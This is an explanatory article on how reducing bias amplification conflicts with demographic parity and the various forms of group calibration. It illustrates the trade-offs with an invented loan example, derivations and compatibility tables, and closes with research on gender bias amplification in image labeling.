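# Why reducing bias amplification can conflict with demographic parity and group calibration

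## What the three targets measure

Bias amplification is the amount by which an automated decision system widens a gap between groups of people that already exists in its data. Researchers in algorithmic fairness use it alongside older measures of whether a system treats groups differently. The best known, demographic parity, holds when a system gives a benefit to the same share of each group. Another, group calibration, holds roughly when the system's predictions are as reliable for one group as for another. A designer might reasonably want all three, but when the groups differ in the recorded data, pursuing one can mean giving up another. Which one the designer has to give up depends on the exact definitions used.

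The literature does not use those terms consistently. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complained of "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation". The terminology has improved little since then. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, still needed a footnote to explain which of two properties they meant by "predictive parity".

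### Rates, gaps and amplification

Suppose a bank uses software to decide who gets a personal loan. The software learns from records of past borrowers, which are labeled positive if the borrower repaid and negative if the borrower defaulted. It gives each new applicant a score that estimates the probability they will repay, and the bank lends to everyone who scores above a chosen threshold. The preferred outcome is the result people want from the decision, which here is the loan. In other settings, it might be a job interview or a low-risk rating from a court.

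Suppose that 70% of past borrowers in one group repaid, and 50% in another. These are the groups' base rates, the share of each group whose recorded label is positive. The advantaged group is the one with the higher base rate, whatever the reason for the difference. The base-rate gap is the advantaged group's base rate minus the other group's, here 20 percentage points.

The bank's decisions have rates of their own. A group's selection rate is the share of its members to whom the system gives the preferred outcome, and the selection gap is again the advantaged group's rate minus the other's. Bias amplification compares the two gaps:

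bias amplification = selection gap − base-rate gap

If the bank approves 75% of the advantaged group and 45% of the other, the selection gap is 30 points. The software has widened the original 20-point gap, so the amplification is +10. Approval rates of 70% and 50% leave the gap unchanged and give zero, while 65% and 55% narrow it and give −10. The amplification falls further if the other group is approved more often. For example, rates of 55% and 65% reverse the gap and give −30.

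Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, use this definition to study software that marks school science answers. The preferred outcome is a high mark, and the groups are English learners and everyone else. Other published versions differ in what they average and in the direction of the comparison, but they use the same subtraction. Wang, Wu and colleagues also show that, within any group, the selection rate minus the base rate equals the share of people the system wrongly selects minus the share it wrongly refuses. Suppose the bank wrongly approves 10% of the advantaged group and wrongly refuses 5%. That group's selection rate is then 75%, compared with a base rate of 70%. If the bank wrongly approves 5% of the other group and wrongly refuses 10%, that group's selection rate is 45%, compared with a base rate of 50%. The amplification of 10 points is the difference between the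 two groups' net errors, +5 and −5 points.

Zero amplification is a weaker guarantee than it sounds because only net errors count. Wang and Russakovsky (2021) point out in *Directional Bias Amplification* that a perfectly accurate system has zero amplification. They consider this an advantage of the measure, because reducing amplification does not conflict with accuracy. But a lottery that ignored the application forms and approved a random 70% of one group and a random 50% of the other would also have zero amplification.

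### Equal decisions and equal errors

Demographic parity holds when the groups' selection rates are equal, so the selection gap is zero. Some authors call it statistical parity or independence. For a lender, *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2022) describes it as comparing the fraction of individuals in each group who get a loan. Repayment does not affect the measure. The online textbook chapter *Group Fairness Metrics* notes that the standard software routine for selection rates accepts the true labels as an input but does not use them.

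Ignoring the labels is a strength where they are poor. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes parity as especially relevant where reliable truth is hard to obtain and the positive outcome is desirable, as with credit. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, consider it a defect for two reasons. A bank could choose its borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, and still satisfy parity as long as the percentages matched. And if the base rates differ, parity rules out even a flawless predictor, one that selects exactly the people who will repay. The second objection is serious if the repayment record is accurate, but a predictor that perfectly matches a skewed record is not flawless.

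Hardt and his co-authors proposed equalized odds instead, which has two conditions. Among people who would repay, the same share of each group must get a loan (equal true-positive rates), and the same must hold among people who would default (equal false-positive rates). A perfect predictor always meets both conditions. A looser version, equal opportunity, requires only equal true-positive rates.

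### Three properties that share the name "calibration"

Equalized odds takes what people did as given and measures how the system treated them, while calibration takes the system's output as given and measures what people then did. The term "calibration" refers to at least three properties that are easy to confuse.

Score calibration by group requires the predicted probabilities to be accurate within each group, so that among applicants to whom the software gives a 70% chance of repaying, 70% repay in each group. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) gives a practical reason for this. If applicants with a score of 70% repaid less often in one group than in the other, a loan officer who knew this would have a clear incentive to treat applicants with the same score differently. Some authors require only that people with the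 same score repay at the same rate in every group, even if that rate differs from the score. The distinction between the two versions rarely matters, because relabelling the scores turns one into the other.

Real credit scores fall short of group calibration. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked credit files to census and tax records for more than 25 million people. Among those aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black individuals fell at least 90 days behind on a payment within the next four years, compared with 47% of White individuals. By that test, the score is too generous to Black borrowers, but an error-based test on the same data gives the opposite result. Horwich (2026), in *Why do some people pay loans on time?*, an account of the research for the Minneapolis Fed, reports that among 25-year-olds with spotless payment histories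 both before and after the score, Black consumers' scores averaged more than 30 points lower than White consumers' scores.

Equal precision applies to decisions instead of scores, and requires that the same share of the people the bank approves repay in each group. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls this predictive parity, and warns that a well-calibrated score can fail it once a decision-maker applies a threshold. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) gives an example of this with an orange and a blue group of 100 people each. In both groups, half of the people with a score of 0.5 are truly positive, as are three quarters of those with a score of 0.75. A threshold just below 0.5 selects 60 people from each group. Most of the selected orange people have the higher score and most of the selected blue people have the lower one, so 40 of the 60 orange people are truly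 positive (67%), compared with 35 of the 60 blue people (58%).

Full predictive parity requires equal precision and also requires that, among the people the bank turns away, the share who would have repaid is the same in both groups. Benger and Ligett call this predictive parity, while other authors call it sufficiency, conditional use accuracy equality or overall predictive parity. It is the natural form of group calibration for yes-or-no decisions, because a decision is in effect a score with two values, and each value must go with the same repayment rate in both groups. It is the hardest of the three for a bank to check, because the people it refused have no loan with it to repay.

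Whether a policy "breaks calibration" depends on which of these definitions an author uses. A proof that it does may be correct for full predictive parity but false for equal precision, and it may be irrelevant to whether the underlying scores are calibrated.

The measures also need different evidence. An auditor checking demographic parity needs only a count of approvals in each group. Bias amplification compares a system with its data, so the auditor also needs a count of positive labels, but doesn't need to know whether the people who got loans were the people who repaid. Calibration in any of its forms requires matching each person's prediction to their outcome, because it concerns whether predictions come true. Since bias amplification doesn't depend on this match, a random lottery can score perfectly on it and fail full predictive parity badly.

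### The record and the trait behind it

So far, "repaid" has meant "repaid according to the file". The file is only evidence of what the bank cares about, which may be the applicant's ability to repay this particular loan. In *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, Yeom and Tschantz (2021) use a distinction from earlier work between the observed label and the "construct", the trait that is truly relevant to the decision. For example, a university wants students who will succeed, but it records whether they graduate within six years. A judge wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but the database records arrests.

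In lending, the gap between the two can be large. In the credit data that Hardt and colleagues used, people were in default if they fell 90 days behind on any account within roughly the next two years. At the common cutoff score of 620, the default rate by that definition is 18%, while the chance of default on an individual new loan is about 2%. Labels for a lending system could use either definition of default, and the base rates would be very different.

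The gaps between groups raise the same difficulty. Bakker and colleagues found that by age 30, 73% of Black individuals had a payment at least 90 days overdue on their credit report, against 36% of White individuals. If a clean report is the positive label, the base rates are 27% and 64%, a gap of 37 points. Income and wealth together account for about a third of this gap at most, so much of it may not reflect ability to repay. The most common overdue entries are phone, television, electricity and gas bills that went to collection agencies, followed by medical bills. Mortgages, car loans and credit cards make up a much smaller part. A lender that trains a model on these reports is therefore, to some extent, predicting who will fall behind on phone and utility bills.

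But the missed payments did happen, and they help to predict later ones, so the gap may not be just an artefact of record-keeping. The same researchers compared children who moved at different ages and estimate that at least half of the difference in repayment between hometowns comes from where people grew up. They also find suggestive evidence that this extends to the racial gap. A base-rate gap can reflect a real difference in the trait, a skew in what gets recorded, or both, and a real difference can itself have unjust causes.

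The two extreme assumptions are "What You See Is What You Get", under which the record reflects the trait accurately, and "We're All Equal", under which the groups do not differ in the trait and the whole recorded gap is spurious. Yeom and Tschantz think neither is likely to hold in practice, but the two assumptions explain a good deal of disagreement. They define disparity amplification, a concept related to bias amplification, as a gap in a system's decisions that is larger than the gap in the trait. If the record is accurate, the bank that approves 70% and 50% does not amplify the disparity. If the groups are equal, the same bank amplifies it by the full 20 points, and only demographic parity would avoid this. If 12 of the 20 recorded points are real, the decision gap of a bank with zero bias amplification still exceeds the real gap by 8 points.

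Wang and Russakovsky concede that their own metric relies on the assumption that the truth exists and that the labels capture it. They write that when labels come from something like arrest records, one might argue that a system with no bias amplification is necessarily unfair, because it carries past bias forward.

Statistics on decisions, labels and groups also cannot show which situation a lender is in. Hardt and colleagues demonstrate this with two imaginary worlds. In one, the chance of repayment depends only on wealth, which differs between groups, so the best score is wealth. In the other, the best score uses group membership or a stand-in for it, such as the languages spoken at home. Many people would judge these two scores very differently, but the joint distribution of scores, groups and outcomes is identical in both worlds, so every measure defined above would give the same result.

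Suppose a lender sets out to reduce its software's bias amplification, measured against the record, to zero or below. If it succeeds, what happens to demographic parity and to each kind of calibration?

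## Two thousand loan applicants under five decision rules

In this invented example, a bank has 2,000 loan applicants, 1,000 in each of two groups. In group A, the advantaged group, 600 would repay a loan, and in group B 400 would, so the base rates are 60% and 40% and the base-rate gap is 20 points. The example assumes that the repayment record is accurate and that an auditor can find out how every loan would have turned out, including the loans the bank refused. No real auditor can do this, but the assumption lets us test every definition on the same people.

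### Five ways to decide

A bank that could foresee every outcome would approve the 600 and the 400 and nobody else, with zero amplification.

Real software makes mistakes, so suppose it approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would default in both groups, which satisfies equalized odds. In group A, it approves 480 of the 600 repayers and 80 of the 400 defaulters, or 560 people. In group B, it approves 320 of the 400 repayers and 120 of the 600 defaulters, or 440 people. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 12, an amplification of −8, although nobody set out to shrink it. Group B has more defaulters and fewer repayers than group A, so the software mistakenly approves more of its members (120 versus 80) and mistakenly rejects fewer (80 versus 120).

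A bank can get an amplification of exactly zero by approving 600 applicants from group A and 400 from group B, even if some of its decisions are wrong. If 80% of the people it approves in each group repay, group A has 480 good loans and 120 bad ones, which leaves 120 repayers among the 400 people refused (30%). Group B has 320 good loans and 80 bad ones, which leaves 80 repayers among the 600 refused (13.3%). The approvals are equally reliable in both groups, but a refused applicant from group A is more than twice as likely to be someone who would have repaid.

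Full predictive parity removes that difference. Suppose the bank wants 80% of the people it approves and 20% of the people it refuses to be repayers, in both groups. If it approves *n* people in group A, then 0.8*n* + 0.2(1,000 − *n*) must equal the group's 600 repayers, so *n* is 667. In group B the same sum must equal 400, so *n* is 333. The selection gap is 33.3 points, so the amplification is +13.3.

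Finally, suppose a bank with perfect foresight has to approve equal numbers from the two groups. It could approve 500 from each. In group A, all 500 repay, and the bank turns away 100 people who would have repaid. In group B, it approves all 400 repayers and adds 100 defaulters to reach 500. The selection gap is zero and the amplification is −20.

| Decision rule | Approved in A, B | Amplification (points) | Share of approved who repay in A, B | Share of refused who would have repaid in A, B | Mistakes out of 2,000 |
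|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect prediction | 600, 400 | 0 | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | 0 |
| Equalized odds | 560, 440 | −8 | 85.7%, 72.7% | 27.3%, 14.3% | 400 |
| Matched rates | 600, 400 | 0 | 80%, 80% | 30%, 13.3% | 400 |
| Full predictive parity | 667, 333 | +13.3 | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% | 400 |
| Demographic parity | 500, 500 | −20 | 100%, 80% | 20%, 0% | 200 |

The equalized odds, matched rates and full predictive parity rules each make 400 mistakes, so they are equally accurate. Their amplification ranges from −8 to +13.3 because their mistakes affect different people. The demographic parity rule makes fewer mistakes only because it starts from perfect predictions.

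### Why parity and equalized odds narrow the gap

Amplification is the selection gap minus the base-rate gap. Demographic parity requires a selection gap of zero, so under parity amplification equals minus the base-rate gap. Zero amplification and parity therefore cannot both hold unless the base rates are equal. A bank that reduces its amplification from +10 to zero moves toward parity but still has a selection gap of 20 points. To reach parity, it would need an amplification of −20.

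For equalized odds, start with the people a bank approves in one group, who are either repayers or defaulters:

selection rate = base rate × true-positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate

Equalized odds makes the two error-related rates the same in both groups, so only the base rate differs. Subtracting group B's equation from group A's gives:

selection gap = base-rate gap × (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

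In the example, the approval gap is 20 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 12 points. The multiplier in parentheses cannot exceed one, so equalized odds never amplifies a gap. It preserves the gap only if the bank approves every repayer and no defaulter. Yeom and Tschantz prove the same for outcomes with more than two categories, as long as the record is accurate. Because perfect prediction also satisfies equalized odds, they prefer this criterion when the record can be trusted.

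The multiplier can also be zero, and then equalized odds and parity both hold. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) illustrates this with an invented mortgage lender that has 6,000 applicants with long work experience, a third of whom repay on time, and 2,000 young applicants, a tenth of whom do. A classifier that selects 70% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in both groups selects 43% of the experienced applicants and 34% of the young ones. The lender could select 30% of each group and still select 70% of repayers, but then it would select 10% of the experienced defaulters and 26% of the young ones. To equalize both selection rates and error rates, it would have to select repayers and defaulters at the same rate, say 30% of each, which amounts to a lottery.

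The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends a check equivalent to demographic parity when an agency uses profiling to choose people for closer investigation. Bargh and colleagues, who work at the research centre of the Dutch justice ministry, want agencies to compare base rates before relying on this check.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) gives an inequality for the trade-off that arises between a lottery and perfect prediction. The gap in selection rates plus the gap in true-positive or false-positive rates, whichever is larger, must be at least the base-rate gap times the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates in either group. The equalized odds rule in the example has a selection gap of 12 points and no gap in error rates, which is exactly the minimum. The demographic parity rule is also at its minimum. It approves 83.3% of repayers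 and no defaulters in group A, and 100% of repayers and 16.7% of defaulters in group B. The gap in error rates is therefore 16.7 points, which equals the 20-point base-rate gap times 0.833. The bank can choose whether the disparity appears in selection rates, error rates or both, but it cannot remove the disparity altogether if its decisions are to be informative.

### Why full predictive parity widens it

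The repayers in each group are either among the people the bank approved or among the people it refused:

base rate = selection rate × precision + (1 − selection rate) × share of positives among the refused

Full predictive parity makes precision and the share among the refused equal across groups. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's and rearranging gives:

selection gap = base-rate gap ÷ (precision − share of positives among the refused)

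In the example, the gap in decisions is 20 ÷ (0.8 − 0.2), or 33.3 points. The bank divides the gap in the record by 0.6 here, whereas it multiplied that gap by 0.6 under equalized odds. Yeom and Tschantz reach the same conclusion by swapping the roles of decision and outcome in their proof about equalized odds. This reverses the inequality, so the gap in decisions must be at least as large as the gap in the record.

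If 80% of approved applicants and 20% of refused applicants repay, approving 600 people in group A and refusing 400 would account for only 560 of its 600 repayers (480 approved and 80 refused). The bank must approve more people to account for the other 40. In group B, the same calculation gives more repayers than the group has, so the bank must approve fewer people.

The gap grows as the prediction gets worse. If 70% of approved applicants repaid and 30% of refused applicants would have repaid, the bank would have to approve 75% of group A and 25% of group B, an amplification of +30. Yeom and Tschantz show that the gap can grow until the groups are almost totally separated. The bank could approve 990 people in group A and 10 in group B. If 596 of the 990 and 6 of the 10 repay, precision is about 60% in both groups, and about 40% of the people refused in each group would have repaid. The bank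 would pass the test while deciding almost entirely by group. Yeom and Tschantz conclude that this kind of parity is unsuitable for preventing disparities in decisions.

So unless prediction is perfect, a rule with zero or negative amplification cannot have full predictive parity. The only mathematical exception is a rule that approves applicants who repay less often than those it refuses. The divisor is then negative and the selection gap reverses, but no lender would want such a rule.

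Equal precision on its own is much easier to keep. The matched rates rule achieves it with zero amplification, and also satisfies equal opportunity, the looser version of equalized odds, because it approves 80% of the repayers in each group. A bank with perfect foresight could combine equal precision with demographic parity by approving 400 repayers from each group. Every loan would be repaid, so an audit of only those loans would miss the difference among the refused applicants. In group A, 200 of the 600 refused would have repaid, compared with none of the 600 in group B.

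Equal precision and equalized odds can also coexist when base rates are unequal, but only if the bank makes either no bad loans or no good ones. This is Chouldechova's result, which Matsui Smola and Smola derive again. For instance, the bank could approve half of the repayers in each group and no defaulters, which would mean 300 loans in one group and 200 in the other, and an amplification of −10.

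These combinations are possible in theory, but a bank with an ordinary score may not want to use the rules that achieve them. *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* works out the most profitable decisions under each requirement. For equal precision, the best policy is a separate threshold for each group, but in some populations one of those thresholds is an upper limit, so the bank lends to that group's least promising applicants instead of its most promising ones. Full predictive parity needs more complicated rules, which create unfairness within every group but one. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) extends the analysis to a wide range of fairness measures and again finds cases where the best rule favors people who are less likely to succeed. The available trade-offs depend on the population, what the decision-maker values and the fairness measure, not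 on whether engineers adjust the data, the training or the final decisions.

These equalities are also unlikely to arise by accident. *Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios* considers calibrated scores where, roughly, the advantaged group's share of applicants rises with the score. When base rates differ, decisions based on such scores have unequal selection rates, error rates and precision across groups.

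### Why parity and full predictive parity exclude each other

The equation for the base rate also shows that a bank can satisfy both demographic parity and the strict form of group calibration, full predictive parity, only if the groups have equal base rates. Demographic parity makes the selection rate the same in each group. Full predictive parity does the same for precision and for the share of repayers among refused applicants. Everything on the right-hand side of the equation is then equal across the groups, so the base rates on the left must be equal too.

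Matsui Smola and Smola prove this for scores with any number of values. If the same share of each group receives each score, and people with a given score repay at the same rate in both groups, then both groups must contain the same share of repayers. Unlike most of the other conflicts, this one holds however good the predictions are. Perfect prediction satisfies both equalized odds and full predictive parity, and a lottery satisfies both equalized odds and demographic parity, but neither resolves this conflict. Perfect prediction breaks demographic parity. Giving everyone the same score breaks calibration, because people with that score repay 60% of the time in group A and 40% in group B.

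### The mistakes behind a negative value

Wang and colleagues explain why amplification rises in school marking by accounting for errors, and the same method shows which mistakes push it below zero. The gap narrows when a rule refuses repayers in group A or approves defaulters in group B, and it widens when the rule approves defaulters in group A or refuses repayers in group B. Amplification is the widening total minus the narrowing total, with each mistake counted as a share of its own group.

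| Decision rule | Narrowing mistakes (A refused + B approved) | Widening mistakes (A approved + B refused) | Amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | 12 + 12 = 24 | 8 + 8 = 16 | −8 |
| Matched rates | 12 + 8 = 20 | 12 + 8 = 20 | 0 |
| Full predictive parity | 6.7 + 6.7 = 13.3 | 13.3 + 13.3 = 26.7 | +13.3 |
| Demographic parity | 10 + 10 = 20 | 0 | −20 |

A system with negative amplification must therefore refuse some people in the advantaged group who would have repaid, or approve some in the other group who would not, and these mistakes must outweigh the opposite ones. This is a reason not to treat a negative value as simply better than zero. If the record is accurate, each point below zero requires at least one point of mistakes across the two groups.

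This limits accuracy. If amplification is −*x* points, the two groups' error rates add up to at least *x*, so they average at least *x*/2. Yeom and Tschantz prove that under demographic parity, accuracy averaged over the two groups is at most one minus half the gap between the groups. With a 20-point gap, the maximum is 90%, and the rule that approves 500 applicants from each group reaches it with 200 mistakes. Yeom and Tschantz also prove a version of this limit for systems that close only part of the gap.

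Approving any equal number of applicants from each group, between 400 and 600, gives the same accuracy and amplification as approving 500, but the mistakes can be very different. Yeom and Tschantz's construction predicts one group perfectly and puts all the mistakes in the other. With 600 approvals each, for example, the bank makes 200 bad loans in group B and no mistakes in group A. With 400 each, it makes no bad loans but turns away 200 good customers in group A.

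*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) shows how a bank with full information would choose between approving defaulters in group B and refusing repayers in group A, the two mistakes that narrow the gap. For each kind of mistake, the bank loses a constant amount of utility per point of narrowing, and that amount is lower in the smaller group, other things being equal. The groups in the example are equal in size, so a bank that minds both mistakes equally has no reason to prefer either. If defaults cost it more than missed customers, it will refuse repayers in group A. If group B had only 100 members, approving one extra defaulter there would narrow the gap by a whole point, while refusing one repayer in group A would narrow it by a tenth of a point.

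The ceiling matters less for ordinary software, which is rarely 90% accurate. In the example, a bank could move from full predictive parity to equalized odds, and lower amplification from +13.3 points to −8, without making any more mistakes. Its software may not be able to do this, but lowering amplification need not reduce accuracy when the system already makes many mistakes that widen the gap.

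Equalized odds, however, requires more mistakes than necessary to narrow a gap. A bank with perfect foresight could reach 560 and 440 approvals with just 80 mistakes, by refusing 40 repayers in group A and approving 40 defaulters in group B. Under equalized odds, the same approvals require 400 mistakes. Matsui Smola and Smola derive this minimum from the share of the gap that remains. When half of all applicants would repay, the error rate is at least half the share of the gap removed. Here the bank has removed 40% of the gap, so the error rate is at least 20%. Removing the whole gap this way would take 1,000 mistakes, the same number expected from deciding each application by coin toss.

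All these losses assume that the recorded gap is real. Yeom and Tschantz's limit on accuracy depends on the gap in the trait itself, so if only 12 of the 20 points are real, accuracy under parity can reach 94%. If none are, perfect prediction satisfies parity and nothing is lost. They also prove that parity never produces a gap in decisions larger than the gap in the trait, whether or not the record is accurate. This follows almost immediately, because parity makes the gap in decisions zero. Their measure ignores the direction of a gap, so it would treat approval rates of 40% for group A and 60% for group B as no worse than the original 60% and 40%, although the amplification is −40 points.

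### What calibration does to average scores

So far the bank has only approved or rejected applicants. If it uses scores instead, calibration by group makes each group's average score equal its base rate. Suppose 500 people in group A have a score of 80% and the other 500 have a score of 40%, so the average is 60%. If the scores are calibrated, 400 of the first 500 and 200 of the others repay, which is also 60% of the group. The same reasoning applies to any set of calibrated scores, so the gap between the two groups' average scores equals the gap between their base rates, as Yeom and Tschantz prove.

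A bank that narrows the gap in average scores must therefore give up some calibration. To reduce the gap from 20 points to 12, it could lower group A's average to 56% and raise group B's to 44%, making each wrong by 4 points, or it could leave group A's average unchanged and raise group B's to 48%, making group B's wrong by 8. However the bank narrows the gap, the errors add up to at least the amount of the reduction, which is 8 points here and would be 20 if the averages were made equal. Matsui Smola and Smola state this as an inequality that holds for any score. The inequality applies only to averages, and a bank that applies a threshold to calibrated scores can still end up with a selection gap of almost any size.

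Correct average scores do not guarantee calibration. A lottery that gave a score of 100% to 600 people in group A and 400 in group B, and zero to everyone else, would also get the averages right. Base rate tracking requires the gap between the groups' average scores to match the gap between their base rates, which amounts to zero amplification for scores. Some philosophers had proposed this criterion as an alternative to calibration, which is strictly stronger. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) proves that base rate tracking, like calibration, conflicts with equalized odds except in trivial cases.

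The conflict with calibration itself is better known. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that, unless base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, scores cannot be calibrated and also have equal averages for repayers in both groups and equal averages for defaulters in both groups. If the full predictive parity rule's two decisions are treated as scores of 80% and 20%, repayers average 73.3% in group A and 60% in group B, while defaulters average 40% and 26.7%. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but applicants in group A average 13.3 points more than applicants in group B who would behave the same way.

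Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that relaxing the requirements slightly does not help much. Matsui Smola and Smola give a bound that is easy to apply. Suppose a bank in the example has calibrated scores, and allows the average score for repayers and the average score for defaulters each to differ by at most 2 points between groups. Its scores must then be within 10 points of the true outcome on average, counting repayment as 100 and default as zero. Calibrated scores of 80% and 20% are off by 32 points on average, so the bank would need far more accurate software.

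### The frontier between calibration and parity

A bank that cannot have both calibration by group and equal average scores may want to know how much of one it must give up for the other. Chzhen, Giraud and Stoltz (2021) answer this in *A Unified Approach to Fair Online Learning via Blackwell Approachability* for a forecaster who handles applicants one at a time against an opponent called Nature. In each round, the forecaster sees an applicant's features but not their group and announces a probability, and Nature chooses the outcome. Over many rounds, the calibration error adds up how far the announced probabilities were from the results in each group, and the parity violation is the difference between the groups' average forecasts.

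When Nature also sees only the features, the lowest achievable calibration error is the distance between the groups' feature distributions minus the parity violation the forecaster allows, apart from rounding. The distance is the largest gap between the groups in the share of applicants who fit any one description. If that gap is largest for a description that fits 70% of group A and 40% of group B, the distance is 30 points. A forecaster who allows a parity violation of 10 points will then have a calibration error of at least about 20 points. If the groups have identical feature distributions, the calibration error and the parity violation can both be close to zero.

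Calibration error and parity violation total 30 points here even if the base-rate gap is only 20, because the result covers the worst case. In that case, repayment depends on exactly the features that distinguish the groups, so the base-rate gap is as large as the features allow. A bank with a fixed set of applicants faces the smaller minimum derived above, 20 points. The total rises to about 100 points if repayment can also depend on the group itself, since two applicants with identical forms may then have different chances of repaying.

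The conflict disappears if calibration only has to hold for all applicants together. Chzhen and colleagues show that this weaker requirement is always compatible with parity. In this example, the bank can give all 2,000 applicants a score of 50%, and 1,000 of them will repay. The forecast is correct overall, but too low for group A and too high for group B.

### Which targets can hold together

The table assumes that the groups' base rates differ, that the record is accurate, and that within each group approved applicants repay at least as often as refused applicants. "Always" means that meeting the first target guarantees meeting the second, subject to any condition in the last column.

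| Pair of targets | Compatible? | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity and negative amplification | Always | Amplification equals minus the base-rate gap |
| Equalized odds and negative amplification | Always | Prediction must be imperfect; otherwise amplification is zero |
| Score calibration by group and an unchanged gap in average scores | Always | Each group's average score equals its base rate |
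| Equal precision and zero or negative amplification | Sometimes | The share of repayers among the refused must differ between groups, unless prediction is perfect |
| Equal precision and demographic parity | Sometimes | The share of repayers among the refused must differ between groups |
| Equal precision and equalized odds | Sometimes | Only if the bank makes no bad loans, or no good ones |
| Demographic parity and equalized odds | Sometimes | Only if repayers and defaulters have the same chance of approval |
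| Equalized odds and zero amplification | Sometimes | Only with perfect prediction |
| Full predictive parity and zero amplification | Sometimes | Only with perfect prediction |
| Full predictive parity and equalized odds | Sometimes | Only with perfect prediction |
| Score calibration by group and equal average scores for people with the same outcome | Sometimes | Only with perfect prediction |
| Demographic parity and zero amplification | Never | Parity removes the gap that zero amplification preserves |
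| Full predictive parity and demographic parity | Never | Together they would require equal base rates |
| Full predictive parity and negative amplification | Never | The selection gap is at least as large as the base-rate gap |
| Score calibration by group and a narrower gap in average scores | Never | At least one group's average score would differ from its base rate |

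## Gender labels in image recognition

The target of zero bias amplification comes from image recognition, where the decisions are labels on photographs. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) found that software trained on everyday photographs linked activities and objects to gender more strongly than its training data did. They proposed ways to measure this effect and to bring the software's labels closer to the gender ratios in the training data.

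### Matching the training ratios

Zhao and colleagues used two image collections, imSitu and MS-COCO (COCO for short). Each imSitu photograph has labels for the activity it shows, such as cooking, and for the people and things involved. The researchers kept 212 activities that people commonly perform, with about 60,000 images. COCO has labels for objects such as ovens and keyboards but not for gender, so the researchers took gender from the captions, dropped images whose captions mentioned both a man and a woman, and kept 66 objects that often appear with people.

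The researchers trained conditional random fields, models that score combinations of labels together, on both collections. If a photograph clearly shows cooking, such a model can use that to predict that an unclear object in someone's hand is a spatula, and also that the cook is a woman.

Men were the cooks in 33% of the training images of cooking, but in only 16% of the new images that the model labeled as cooking. Men's share of "serving" fell from 40% to 12%, and their share of "tuning" rose from 88% to 100%. Across the imSitu activities, the majority gender's share rose by an average of 5 percentage points, and by 7.2 points for activities where one gender already had more than 70% of the training images. The figures for COCO were 3.6 and 8.1 points. However, fewer than half of the imSitu activities showed any amplification.

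To get these averages, Zhao and colleagues took the gender shown in more than half of the training images for each activity, and subtracted its share in training from its share in the model's predictions. For cooking, this calculation uses the share of cooks who are women, whereas the definition in the loan example would use the share of women who are cooking.

Their remedy was a set of corpus-level constraints, which apply to the whole collection because a single image has no gender ratio. For each activity, men's share of the predicted labels had to stay within 5 percentage points of their share in training. The algorithm labels every image as usual, checks the ratios, penalizes the labels that push a ratio outside its margin, and labels the images again, for up to 100 rounds. A penalty can change the label of a borderline image, but not of one with strong visual evidence.

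On new imSitu images, the constraints reduced average amplification from 4.2 to 2.5 percentage points, and accuracy fell only from 24.14% to 24.01%. On COCO, amplification fell from 4.0 to 2.1 points with almost no loss of performance. Men's share of the cooks rose from 16% to 20%, still well short of 33%. The number of imSitu activities outside the margin fell from 149 to 102, so most violations remained.

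Zhao and colleagues call this procedure "calibration", but it provides none of the three properties that share that name. The algorithm never checks whether the people it labels as men are men. It adjusts totals, on the assumption that new images have the same gender ratios as the training images.

### An oven, a keyboard and a threshold

In 2021 Wang and Russakovsky re-examined the COCO predictions that Zhao and colleagues had released and found that the 2017 formula can get the sign of a bias wrong. COCO has about 2.5 times as many men as women, so an object with no connection to gender would appear with a man about 71% of the time. Men are only 56% of the people pictured with ovens, which means ovens are associated with women, but the formula counts this as an association with men. The model exaggerated the association with women, and men's share of the predicted ovens was 10 points lower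 than in the data. The formula gives −0.10 for this, as if the model had reduced a bias.

The formula can also give a false zero when there are more than two groups, because it counts only groups with more than an even share of the label. Suppose 40 of 50 people in one group are painting, 10 of 50 in a second group, and 20 of 30 in a third. A model labels the first group correctly, misses every painter in the second, and labels everyone in the third as painting. The gap between the second and third groups' painting rates grows from 47 percentage points in the data to 100 in the model's labels. But only the first group has more than a third of the painters, and its share is 40 of 70 in both the data and the labels, so the measured amplification is zero.

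A third fault is that the formula merges two kinds of error. A person's gender may influence which objects a model reports, or the objects may influence which gender it reports. Zhao and colleagues had found that men's share of the people with keyboards rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions. Wang and Russakovsky measured the two directions separately. In images of men, the model reported keyboards less often than they appeared (0.20% of images, against 0.32%). In images with keyboards, it reported a man 78% of the time, when the true figure was 70%. The amplification seemed to come from how the model recognized gender, so retraining it to recognize keyboards would have been the wrong fix.

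Their replacement formula gives each direction its own score. For the influence of gender on objects, it works as follows:

1. For each group and object, subtract the object's true rate in that group from its predicted rate.
2. Keep the sign of the result if the group and the object occur together more often than chance would predict, and reverse it if they do not.
3. Average the results over all groups and objects.

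With two groups and one label, this measure is half the bias amplification defined for the bank. If the base rates are 70% and 50% and the bank approves 75% and 45%, the changes are +5 and −5 points. Reversing the sign of the second change and averaging the two gives 5 points, while the bank's bias amplification is 10 points.

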